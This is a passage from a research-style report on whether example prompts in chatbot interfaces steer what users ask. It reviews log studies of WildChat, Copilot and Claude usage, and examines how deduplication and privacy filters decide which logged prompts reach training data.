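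The effect on browsing as a whole was tiny, because visits of this kind made up no more than 1 per cent of the total. A 50 per cent rise in them changed only about 0.5 per cent of all page visits. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava argue that the loss matters more than its size suggests, because a rare visit can lead to a whole new group of sites. In their simulation, the icons nearly halved how often the median user reached diverse sources. But that result depends on their assumption that the web consists of two tight clusters of sites with few links between them.

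It is also unclear how far the finding applies to chatbots. The icons showed each person their own favourite sites, so they could narrow one person's browsing without making different people's browsing more alike. Example prompts often show everyone the same few tasks, so they could do both. Browser users also already know many sites they might have visited without the icons. First-time chatbot users may know of almost nothing to ask, so examples could easily give them more ideas than they suppress. If examples both add and suppress ideas, they should help most in the first few sessions and do more harm later. A developer could test this by removing them for experienced users.

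### From examples to training data

The most direct measurement of examples passing into training data comes from datasets that researchers commission. The researchers pay crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write thousands of questions, and include a few sample questions in the instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra et al., 2022) compared the samples with the questions that workers wrote for 14 such datasets.

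For each dataset, the team looked for the phrase of two or more words that recurred most often in the samples. On average, that phrase or a close variant appeared in 72.7 per cent of a dataset's samples and about 60 per cent of the questions that workers wrote. In a dataset that tests whether models know how long events usually last, all three samples and 88 per cent of the workers' questions used "how long", although "what is the duration of" would also have worked.

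In five of the 14 datasets, workers used a pattern from the samples more often than it appeared in the samples themselves. In one called Quoref, 36 per cent of the samples used the form "What is the name", compared with 57 per cent of the training questions. The five datasets had a relatively large number of samples, so giving workers more examples may not be enough to prevent copying.

The 60 per cent figure overstates the copying, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, the team asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without samples. The samples raised the share of questions using "how long" from 38 to 68 per cent, and the share using "What is the name" from 8 to 32 per cent. They also reduced the number of different patterns from ten to four for the first dataset and from nine to five for the second. The test was small,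 but the differences are large.

Parmar and colleagues then trained two versions of each language model, one on only the workers' questions that followed the pattern and the other on all of their questions. The table gives average scores for two sizes of Google's T5 model on the six datasets where the team tested both. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones.

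| Model | Trained on | Score on questions with the pattern | Score on other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Pattern only | 52.6 | 44.0 | 16% |
| T5-base | All questions | 53.2 | 48.0 | 10% |
| T5-large | Pattern only | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8% |
| T5-large | All questions | 54.8 | 53.4 | 3% |

Questions without the pattern may be harder, so a gap in a single row proves little, and comparing rows is more informative. Adding questions without the pattern raised the smaller model's score on such questions by four points, while its score on pattern questions hardly changed. The gain therefore probably came from the variety of the new questions, not just their number. The gap between the two kinds of question was far larger on DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a text. There, a different model trained only on pattern questions scored 76 on those and 32 on the rest. Training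 on all the questions raised its score on the rest slightly.

Repetitive wording harmed the larger T5 model less than the smaller one. Even the larger model has only 770 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot, so the harm to a current model is probably smaller. Test scores could still be misleading, because 62 per cent of the test questions also followed the samples' pattern.

Crowdworkers also have a reason to copy the samples, which show what their employer wants. A chatbot user with a question about her lease has no reason to imitate an example prompt about dinner. The 24 to 30 points are best read as an upper limit on how much example prompts change wording. The study didn't measure topics, and questions that begin "how long" can be about many different events.

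Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples. A developer could do the same with example prompts.

### Measuring the power to steer

These experiments are hard to compare because they count different things, such as purchases, websites and phrases. Performative power offers a common definition. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by any action open to it:

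P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm took action f. The investigator chooses dist, a measure of how far apart the two are, and E is the average over random outcomes.

In the dinner example, let z be 1 if a user asks for a dinner plan and 0 otherwise. Suppose 98 per cent of users would not have asked without the button, and the button leads 5 per cent of them to ask. Then about 49 users in every thousand change from 0 to 1, so the average change in z is 0.049. The firm's performative power is at least 0.049. It may be higher, because another action, such as prefilling the input box with the request, might lead more people to ask.

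An experiment that compares group averages can also miss changes that offset each other. If the button led 5 users in 100 to ask for a dinner plan and put off 1 who would otherwise have asked, the share who asked would rise by 4 percentage points. Under the definition, all 6 count because their behaviour changed.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove that a firm with little performative power (the ability to steer its users) gains little from steering them, so it may as well learn from the data as they are. In their market model, a single firm that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. This suggests that competition, as well as users' needs, limits how far chatbot developers can steer people, though a user with years of saved conversations in one product may not see another as a perfect substitute.

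Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured performative power in web search. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used a browser extension that randomly reordered or hid search results but never added any. It made the changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. The team discarded each person's first four days in case knowing they were in a study changed their behavior. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

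Google's first result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its clicks. When swapped with the third result, it lost more than half of its clicks. In the searches where Google displayed a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total, the combination of a lower position, adverts and boxes cut the first result's clicks by 66 per cent, compared with a page where it came first without adverts or boxes.

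In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore largely preserve almost any order it started with. The same could happen with suggested prompts if a developer sorts them by popularity. Relevance also affected clicks, since Google's own first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension put them there.

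The participants were a convenience sample whom the researchers had contacted personally, but the European Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks for a two-place drop in the British market. The larger problem for chatbots is that the extension acted after people had typed their searches, so it changed which answer they chose rather than what they asked. Chatbot users can also ignore every button, while search users usually need to click something. The results are a reasonable guide to how clicks might divide among several buttons, but they probably greatly overstate how much rearranging the buttons would change the whole log.

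### What chatbot tests have measured

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the example prompts on a chatbot's opening screen and measured what people then asked about. The closest evidence comes from Amplitude, a company that sells software for analysing how people use apps. Lin's *Your AI Chat Box Isn't a Strategy. Where You Put It Is* describes tests the company began in December 2025 on its own AI assistant. New users preferred familiar, clickable content, such as material their teammates used, to prompts about the product's features or an empty chat box. When the assistant instead asked for the user's job title and then suggested questions for that job, the rate at which new users converted (took the step the company wanted) doubled.

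This fits Sun's finding that suggestions work best when they match what people already want. But Amplitude measured engagement and conversion, not topics, and it sells the kind of testing tool that Lin recommends. In another test, Amplitude reduced its home page to little more than a chat box, and use of the assistant rose by 55 per cent. Amplitude has since begun to show people what similar users are asking, which could start information cascades, though Lin writes that it is too early to judge the effect.

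Whether people ask anything also depends on who starts the conversation. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a laboratory study of 28 people looking for content to explore, half had an AI that started the conversation and half had a chat panel they had to open themselves. Only 7 of the 14 people in the second group opened the panel within five minutes. People in the first group found the tool about half as much effort to use and reported no clear loss of control. An example prompt may similarly encourage people to write, even if it doesn't change what they ask about.

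Several studies have found that interfaces change the length of prompts:

- Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive or Neutral?*, randomly varied the tone of a working travel planner. Users wrote longer prompts when the AI sounded enthusiastic than when it was neutral or had no instructions about tone.
- Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, gave 30 people AI suggestions for expanding their prompts as they wrote, which made the prompts longer. The researchers had already set the subject of each story by choosing three nouns.
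- In *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026), people accepted 36 per cent of an assistant's suggestions, and their average search grew from 3.5 to 4.1 words. This study compared the same people before and after, without a control group, so other changes over those weeks could explain part of the difference.

Two other experiments gave participants an opening message or a topic but did not test how this affected what they chose to discuss. *DeliberationBench* (2026) assigned participants a political or social question and put an editable opening message in the text box. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly gave some people a topic to discuss with ChatGPT each day for 28 days and let others choose freely. An AI model then summarised each conversation in a sentence, and a second model sorted the summaries by topic, a method that would suit a test of example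 prompts very well. Both experiments assigned topics, so their results don't show how many people would follow a mere suggestion.

### The missing test

To test how example prompts change what people ask, a developer could randomly assign new users to one of four opening screens. The first group would see an empty box, the second a fixed set of examples, the third examples drawn at random for each person from a large pool, and the fourth personal suggestions. The developer would record every click and sort all requests by topic, whether people clicked or typed them.

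The main result would be the share of people who ask for each kind of task, however they word it. Suppose 2 per cent of the group with the empty box ask for a dinner plan. If 7 per cent of the group with the dinner button ask for one, the button has created new requests. If only 2.5 per cent do, and most of them click the button, it has mainly supplied the wording for people who would have asked anyway. The log would contain many copies of the same sentence in both cases, so counting repeated prompts wouldn't show which had happened.

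After a few months, the developer should remove the examples for half of each group and continue recording. That would show whether people keep using what they learned, as the Chinese shoppers did, or return to their old requests. The developer should also count the people who stop using the chatbot, since they will no longer appear in the log.

The number of people an experiment needs depends on the smallest effect that matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, each group needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the share who ask for the task. Detecting a rise from 2 to 7 per cent takes fewer than 300 people per group. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent takes about 82,000 per group, which is more than Sun's whole experiment included, but any large chatbot has enough users.

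## Whether users come to ask the same things

Until a developer runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from logs that follow the same people for months. The concentration view is correct only if requests become less varied across all users, and each person can settle into narrow habits without that happening. If a tenant always asks about leases and a cook always asks about recipes, the pooled log still contains both subjects. The mix of requests can also change because new people arrive, even if nobody's habits change.

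### Wording settles quickly

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chat sessions by 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024. The sessions come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators gave people free access to the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, if they agreed to share their chats.

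Zhu and colleagues took the first message of each session and separated the request from the wording around it. In "Can you help me plan a week of dinners?", the request is to plan the dinners and the wording is "Can you help me". They then used software to measure how different each piece was from the person's earlier ones, on a scale where identical texts score 0. They counted a piece as a new type if it was not close to any of the earlier ones.

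For the 2,032 regular users, who were active over at least 15 days and held at least ten sessions, two simple formulas fit the averages almost perfectly:

- types of request = 0.645 × sessions + 0.9
- types of wording = ln(sessions + 0.77) + 0.45

People kept bringing new tasks but tried few new ways to ask. After five sessions, the average person had made about four types of request in two types of wording. After 20 sessions, the averages were about 14 types of request and 3.5 types of wording.

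Users did not come to write like one another. The average difference between two people's wording stayed at about 0.156 however many sessions they had held, while the difference between one person's successive sessions was between 0.08 and 0.11 and kept falling. This counts against the concentration view, but the comparison between people covered only wording, not tasks. It also matched people by session number, so one person's tenth session might be months away from another's, and a change that spread to all users in a single month could go undetected.

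### Early words and personal style

Zhu and colleagues also tracked 13 common words and phrases. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29 per cent of later sessions, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else, a ratio of 11.5. The ratios ranged from 5.7 for "I" to 49.4 for "hi". They were only 2.4 for a comma and 2.2 for the letter "b", which have little to do with how someone asks.

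Early sessions may shape later ones, but polite people may also say "please" from the start and never stop. To separate the two, the team fitted this model for each word:

log-odds of using the word in session k = β₀ + β₁ × Early + β₂ × k + b

Early is 1 if the person used the word in the first five sessions and 0 otherwise. β₂ measures gradual change over time, and b is the person's tendency to use the word, assumed to follow a bell curve across users. The effect of early use, β₁, remained large for all 13 words. Early use of "please" multiplied the odds of later use by 79, while the effect of time was tiny.

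The model does not separate early influence from style because it assumes b is unrelated to Early. People who lean towards "please" are the most likely to write it in their first five sessions, so β₁ includes part of that leaning.

Suppose 8 per cent of people write "please" in 60 per cent of their sessions, everyone else writes it in 2 per cent of theirs, and nobody's habits ever change.

| | Invented population with fixed habits | WildChat users |
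|---|---|---|
| Used "please" in the first five sessions | 17% | 17% |
| Later sessions with "please", among those people | 29% | 29% |
| Later sessions with "please", among everyone else | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Fixed personal style can therefore produce nearly the whole pattern. Early influence may still exist, but these logs can't show it, and Zhu and colleagues accept that their data support no causal conclusion. They still advise developers to try to influence users in their first few sessions. They also suggest that "try this" prompts show different ways of asking instead of guessing what the user wants.

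Habits can also loosen when people try a new model. The team found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 on the site and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last ones to GPT-3.5 about as much as a newcomer's early messages differ from one another. But these people chose to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of work in mind.

### Habits and newcomers

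Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked at what people use a chatbot for, which bears more directly on concentration than wording does. They followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of the users were probably new. An AI model assigned each conversation one of nine purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and one of thirty subjects. Hicke and Tomlinson then compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

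Individual users changed little. Their sentences grew 6 to 10 per cent longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0 to 2 per cent. Changes across all users over the same months were about three times as large. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of conversations, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent.

New users caused most of this shift, since people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Suppose 100 existing users make lookups in 60 per cent of their chats, and 100 newcomers, who chat just as much, do so in 40 per cent. The overall share falls to 50 per cent although nobody has changed. A developer who had just added a button for writing tasks could easily mistake the button for the cause.

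Each person's use did become narrower, with the number of different purposes and subjects falling by roughly 10 to 30 per cent between the first and last quarters, among light and heavy users alike. This is a count, so it would also fall if people held fewer conversations later. The drop doesn't show that people settled on the same things, and the most common purpose, looking up facts, was losing share overall. Hicke and Tomlinson add that users may each have changed in a different direction, which averages would hide.

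They repeated the analysis on a larger version of WildChat and found the opposite among light and moderate users, who tried more purposes and subjects over time. The heaviest users showed no clear change. WildChat's users are also unusual. Even among the least active, 14.5 per cent of conversations were about programming and 21.6 per cent about creative writing, compared with 5.1 and 3.5 per cent on Copilot. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so it may count two colleagues in one office as one user, or one person with a phone and a laptop as two. These problems affect Zhu and colleagues' results too.

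Newcomers also complicate the evidence that prompts are becoming terser. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to make public. The share of requests containing politeness markers such as "please" fell from 16.2 to 10.9 per cent. Among prompts that set a task, the share naming the action fell from 62.9 to 48.0 per cent, because more people did things like paste in an essay without saying what they wanted done with it. Šekrst and Karlić say they can't tell whether people changed their habits or different people joined.

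### Measuring variety across all users

Only one of these studies, by Qiu and colleagues, tests whether the whole pool of requests narrows when a new model arrives. Besides building the mathematical model of locked-in beliefs described earlier, they analysed a version of WildChat with about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. An AI model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation", and clustering software arranged them in a hierarchy from specific ideas to broad groups. The main tests used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

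Their measure, lineage diversity, compares pairs of concepts picked at random from people's messages. For each pair, it finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

For example, a tree of 100 concepts might include a cooking branch of 10. If random pairs have nothing in common below the top of the tree, B is 100 and diversity is log 100 / log 100 = 1. If everyone writes only about cooking and most pairs meet only at the top of that branch, B is 10 and diversity is log 10 / log 100 = 0.5. If everyone mentions the same concept, B is 1 and diversity is 0.

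The formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, so exact repeats count heavily. In a tree of a million concepts, if one pair in a thousand were identical and all the others unrelated, the diversity score would be only about 0.5. A popular example prompt, or a single program that sends the same text thousands of times, could therefore lower the score a lot.

To test whether new models narrow people's requests, Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. For example, diversity might be falling by 0.01 a month, then start falling by 0.03 a month on the day the site switches to a new version of GPT. Seasons, word of mouth and changing tastes usually act gradually, so they are unlikely to change the slope on exactly that day. The team fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then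 tested whether the slopes differed by more than chance would explain.

### Results by model

The team studied three switches, one to a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and two to January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Diversity turned downward at the June and GPT-4 switches, and this result was broadly consistent across measures. GPT-4 conversations also became less diverse over the whole year.

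Results were mixed for GPT-3.5 and in the tests on individual heavy users. Of the six measures in the table, depth diversity resembles lineage diversity but is based on how high in the tree two concepts meet. Topic entropy is higher when mentions spread evenly over many topics, and Jaccard distance is higher when two conversations share few topics. A "clear" result is one that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time.

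| Measure | GPT-3.5 over the year | GPT-3.5 at the January switch | Effect of switches on heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, moral and political concepts | Up | Down | Down, not clear |
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | Down | Down | Down, not clear |
| Lineage diversity, templated prompts removed | Up | Not clear | Down, not clear |
| Depth diversity, moral and political concepts | Down | Not clear | Almost none |
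| Topic entropy, moral and political concepts | Not clear | Up, not clear | Down |
| Jaccard distance, moral and political concepts | Up | Not clear | Down |

The second and third rows differ only in whether they include templated prompts, which share the same long opening text and mostly come from software using the site as a free service. The variety of GPT-3.5 requests fell over the year when these prompts were included but rose when they were excluded. The fall therefore came largely from programs, as expected, because the measure is very sensitive to repeats.

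The last column comes from a separate test on the most active 1 per cent of users. The test controlled for differences between individuals, languages and dates, among other things. Version switches had a negative estimated effect on all six measures, but the effect was clear on only two.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occur. Other events could have coincided with a switch, and two of the three switches involve versions from the same month. GPT-4 was also missing from the site between July and November 2023. People may have moved some kinds of work between the two models, although the team doubts that this explains the large gap on moral and political subjects.

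Even a perfectly measured kink would not show that training on users' conversations caused it, because a new version of GPT can differ from the old one in many ways and people may react to any of them. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat's conversations. They argue that this doesn't matter if WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general, but Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison gives good reason to doubt that such a site attracts typical users.

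### Longer histories and newer data

The longest personal histories suggest wider use. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, which covered about two years on average. Unlike WildChat's users, these people did not know when they chatted that researchers would later read their conversations. An AI model named the topic of each conversation, and the team grouped the topics into 40 categories.

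The average participant's topics became more varied, with Shannon diversity rising from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the calculation used natural logarithms, the usual choice, this is equivalent to going from about 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5. Part of the rise may reflect heavier use, because people who chat more tend to touch on more topics. The team recruited only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the sample leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and soon gave up.

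In the same period, the share of conversations in which users accepted at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent. Across the whole dataset, users accepted about 43 per cent of the suggestions. Karnam and colleagues counted a suggestion as accepted if the user took up a follow-up that ChatGPT had proposed or gave it the information it had asked for. This definition is broad, so a user who answers "four" when ChatGPT asks how many people are coming to dinner has accepted a suggestion without changing the subject. Longer conversations also give users more chances to accept one. Still, topics became more varied while suggestions became more common, which is hard to reconcile with a strong narrowing effect.

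Company data also show chats becoming less concentrated on the most common tasks. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sorted a million conversations on Claude's consumer website by the work task they resembled. The ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of conversations in November 2025 and 19 per cent in February 2026. The drop came partly from programmers moving to other Anthropic products, students being on holiday, and new, more casual users asking personal questions. Among requests that developers' software sends to Claude, the top ten tasks rose from 28 per cent in August 2025 to 33 per cent in February 2026, so the range of requests in a model's logs can narrow in one product while widening in another.

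People who had joined Claude at least six months earlier used it for slightly more varied tasks than newer users did, with 20.7 per cent of their conversations in the top ten tasks against 22.2 per cent. Anthropic did not follow the same people over time, so this does not show that people's requests become more varied with experience. The longer-standing users are those who found Claude useful enough to stay, and their work may always have been more varied.

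### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree partly because some sorted requests more finely than others. Zhu and colleagues would count a wedding speech, a cover letter and a poem as three types of request, but all three could fall under one of Hicke and Tomlinson's nine purposes. Someone can therefore keep bringing new tasks while the range of purposes shrinks. Time and product also matter, since Copilot users in mid-2024 had a search-engine chatbot for at most six months, while Karnam and colleagues followed people using a more capable ChatGPT well into 2025.

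Most plausibly, people settle early into their own ways of asking, bring new tasks as their lives require, and do not generally become more like one another. Changes in the pool of requests then depend more on who joins than on existing users growing alike. The main evidence against this is the drops in diversity that Qiu and colleagues found, which may be real for moral and political subjects among WildChat's users but not apply to most requests. The evidence so far favours the needs view for chat use, though not decisively, because nobody has directly measured whether ordinary users' tasks converge.

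If early habits last, the first screen matters more than its few clicks suggest, because it reaches people before their habits form. WildChat gives a rough upper limit for its effect on later wording. People who wrote "help" in their first five sessions used it in 17 per cent of later sessions, compared with 1 per cent for other people. Suppose a button reading "Help me plan a week of cheap dinners" leads 5 per cent of newcomers to use the word when they otherwise wouldn't have. The share of all later sessions containing "help" would rise from about 2.0 to 2.8 per cent if early use caused the whole gap, and would not rise at all if personal style explains it.

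None of these studies recorded which examples users saw on the opening screen, so we can't tell from them where between those limits the true answer is. A person who wrote "help me" in her first session may have copied the text of a button or may always write that way.

### What would change the verdict

Randomly assigning opening screens, as in the test proposed earlier, would also separate the influence of early prompts from personal style, because chance would decide which words each newcomer saw. The developer would need to vary the wording as well as the task, showing some newcomers "Help me plan a week of dinners" and others "Plan a week of dinners". The analysis should include everyone assigned to each screen, even people who ignored the prompt.

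By the formula from the previous section, the developer would need about 6,000 people still using the chatbot in each group to detect a rise from 2.0 to 2.8 per cent in a single later session. Many newcomers will have left by then. Karnam and colleagues report that nearly 95 per cent of WildChat's users held only one conversation. At that rate, the developer would need to enrol about 120,000 newcomers per group.

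The developer should also draw random pairs of people from the same group each month and measure how similar their tasks are. If the tasks of people who saw the same examples stayed more alike than those of people who saw an empty box, long after the examples were removed, that would be the first direct evidence from a chatbot for the concentration view. If the difference disappeared within weeks, users' own needs would be the better explanation.

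A weaker check could use data that companies already publish. In June 2026 Anthropic began breaking down its usage figures by month. If it also published the dates on which it changed Claude's opening screen, outsiders could look for sudden shifts in the mix of tasks after each change, although new models and new users often arrive at the same time and could also change the mix.

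## Which logged prompts end up in training data

A logged prompt can end up in training data only if the user's settings allow it and the prompt isn't removed during cleaning. Cleaning includes deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly identical items. Consent and cleaning can each weaken the effect of an example prompt, but they can also change the mix of requests for reasons unrelated to example prompts. Chatbot companies keep their logs private, so the best evidence of what a raw log contains comes from two public collections.

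### How repetitive raw logs are

The larger collection is WildChat-4.8M, a later release of the WildChat data. Hicke and Tomlinson examined about 3.2 million of its conversations and classed conversations as templated when at least 100 of them began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39 per cent of the conversations. The ten most common make up nearly 17 per cent, and the other 764 average about 900 conversations each.

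The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a playful character for a group chat in Blockman Go, a gaming app. The next, with 145,547, is a request for descriptions to feed into Midjourney, an image generator. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found one template in 81,196 of 478,498 English conversations, or 17 per cent, in an earlier release of WildChat.

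The other collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds a million conversations from a free website that 210,000 people used between April and August 2023. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) found the sentence "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" in it almost 1,000 times. That is about 0.1 per cent of the English conversations, but few people would come up with it independently.

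### Where the repeats come from

Most of the repeats probably come from programmers who used scripts to send requests to these free sites instead of paying for an API, the usual way for software to send requests to a model. The ten most common WildChat templates include instructions for sorting job adverts, labelling names in financial texts, translating recipes into French and describing films in Russian.

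Nine of the ten templates appeared in sudden bursts after September 2024. During these bursts, the number of internet addresses also jumped and the share of conversations from returning users fell. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everything after that date from their main analysis. Removing the templates cut the bursts by more than half, but traffic still looked abnormal, so the 39 per cent figure probably leaves out some automated use.

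Conversations that start from a template can also include messages from real people. The Blockman Go conversations all open with the same instructions, but the text after them probably includes remarks that players typed. The Midjourney template did not arrive in the late bursts, and some people may have found it online and pasted it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes WildChat's image-generation templates to bots.

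These counts don't measure the effect of developers' example prompts. Each template counted has a shared 500-character opening, while an example-prompt button usually holds one short line, and neither collection marks the prompts that began as a developer's example. The counts are also a poor guide to the logs that companies train on. For example, software that uses Claude normally goes through the API, which Anthropic excludes from its consumer training policy.

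### How researchers clean logs

OpenAI described an early version of the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers try out models. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model, a pop-up warned them that OpenAI could use their prompts to train later models. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get for those.

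The team then removed prompts that shared a long opening and kept at most 200 from each user. The paper's appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organisation, which would be much stricter for a company with many staff. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts, so at least 155 users or organisations supplied them. The team also kept each user's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, so the model could not score well just by learning one customer's habitual requests.

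Later researchers have used several other rules on the public collections:

- Naous and colleagues counted every run of seven words in users' opening prompts, read the most frequent ones and removed the templates they found. They were training a model to imitate users, so a repeated prompt would have taught it directly to repeat that prompt.
- Karvonen and colleagues grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. They used the remaining prompts to test and train models on predicting how a change to a prompt alters the answer.
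- Schneider and colleagues, who were studying how people talk to AI, removed any opening message that appeared more than three times. They also removed conversations whose opening messages had the same first or last 25 characters.
- Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, were building a test of factual accuracy. They removed duplicates, prompts with masked personal details, and any prompt whose Jaccard similarity to another exceeded 0.9. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two texts share, such as words, divided by the number of different items in both.

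| Team | Collection | Prompts or conversations before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | 777,000 | 295,000 | 62% |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M, English, at least 32 characters | 516,771 | 294,333 | 43% |
| Naous and colleagues | WildChat, English | 478,498 | 384,336 | 20% |

The amount of repetition found in a log depends heavily on the rule used to identify duplicates. The single template with 81,196 copies probably accounts for most of what Naous and colleagues deleted. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues removed more prompts for containing masked personal details than for being duplicates.

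Each rule also makes its own mistakes. "Can you help me with this" is exactly 25 characters long, so the rule that Schneider and colleagues used would treat a question about a lease and a question about a poem as copies if both began that way. A similarity threshold of 0.9 works well on long templates but can miss near-copies of short prompts. Two prompts that each contain 200 distinct words and share 195 of them score 195/205, or 0.95, and count as duplicates. But "Plan a week of cheap dinners" and the same sentence with "please" at the end score only 6/7, or 0.86, so both stay.

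A cap on prompts per user stops one enthusiast or one script from filling the dataset, but it doesn't filter out prompts from a common nudge, such as an example-prompt button that thousands of people each click once. It would also have missed much of the automated traffic in WildChat, which came from many different addresses.

### What a cap does to a suggested prompt

Suppose a log holds 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 would be for dinner plans and 1,000 about leases if there were no dinner button. The button leads 5 per cent of the people with other requests to ask for a dinner plan instead. Of these 4,900 people, 3,000 send the button's exact words and 1,900 write their own version. The developer then keeps at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters.

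| | No button | With the button | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the button | 0 | 3,000 | 5 |
| Dinner plans in people's own words | 2,000 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Lease questions | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Everything else | 97,000 | 92,150 | 92,150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 97,005 |
| Dinner plans as a share of the total | 2.0% | 6.9% | 4.0% |

The cap removes nearly all the copies, but dinner plans are still twice as common as they would have been without the button. The paraphrases remain because the button's text is only 28 characters long, so any change to it makes a different opening. A rule that compared only the first 25 characters would catch prompts that just added words to the end of the button's text, but not one that began "I need seven cheap dinners".

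No cap can restore the 50 lease questions that people never asked. A cap also treats a click that replaced another request the same as a click by someone who wanted a dinner plan anyway. If all 2,000 people who already wanted one had clicked the button instead of typing, the cap would have deleted nearly all their requests too. Dinner plans would then make up 2.0 per cent of the total, but that share would be right only by accident, because the button would have created almost all the remaining dinner plan requests.

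Developers could catch paraphrases of an example prompt by grouping prompts by meaning, as the ByteDance team did when it corrected for popularity. But thousands of people need help with the same lease clause, and cutting prompts with similar meanings would remove their requests too. To tell which requests came from the example, the developer has to know which users saw its button.

Writing new prompts can fill the gap that a cap leaves. For the first InstructGPT model, OpenAI asked contractors to invent varied tasks and to write prompts for uses that people had described when they applied for access. OpenAI needed these prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to the older GPT-3. Many gave it text to continue instead, such as a list of baby names with the next number left blank. Once a model that followed instructions was available, customers supplied most of the instructions themselves,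 so the new model changed the prompts available to train the next one.

### Filters that favour generic requests

Filters for personal information could strengthen a button's effect on training data. OpenAI removed prompts with personally identifying details from the InstructGPT training data. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 31 per cent of the prompts that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues started with contained masked personal details. A lease question may well include a landlord's name or an address, but the button's text, "Plan a week of cheap dinners", contains neither and always passes the filter. Developers can reduce this bias by masking the details and keeping the prompt. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate" sensitive data, which leaves open how often it does each.

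Quality filters can also remove unusual requests. After removing duplicates, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used clustering software to sort their prompts into topics, and discarded the 48.5 per cent that fitted no cluster to remove overly specific requests. They then favoured prompts that would interest a broad audience. These choices are sensible for a short test of factual accuracy, but a developer who chose training prompts the same way would narrow the data far more than any button in this report's examples.

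Other filters make button prompts less likely to be included. Karvonen and colleagues dropped transcripts shorter than 400 characters because short prompts tend to produce generic answers. This would have excluded any conversation that contained only the dinner button's text.

### Whose chats the settings leave in

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reached the same conclusion about the default settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

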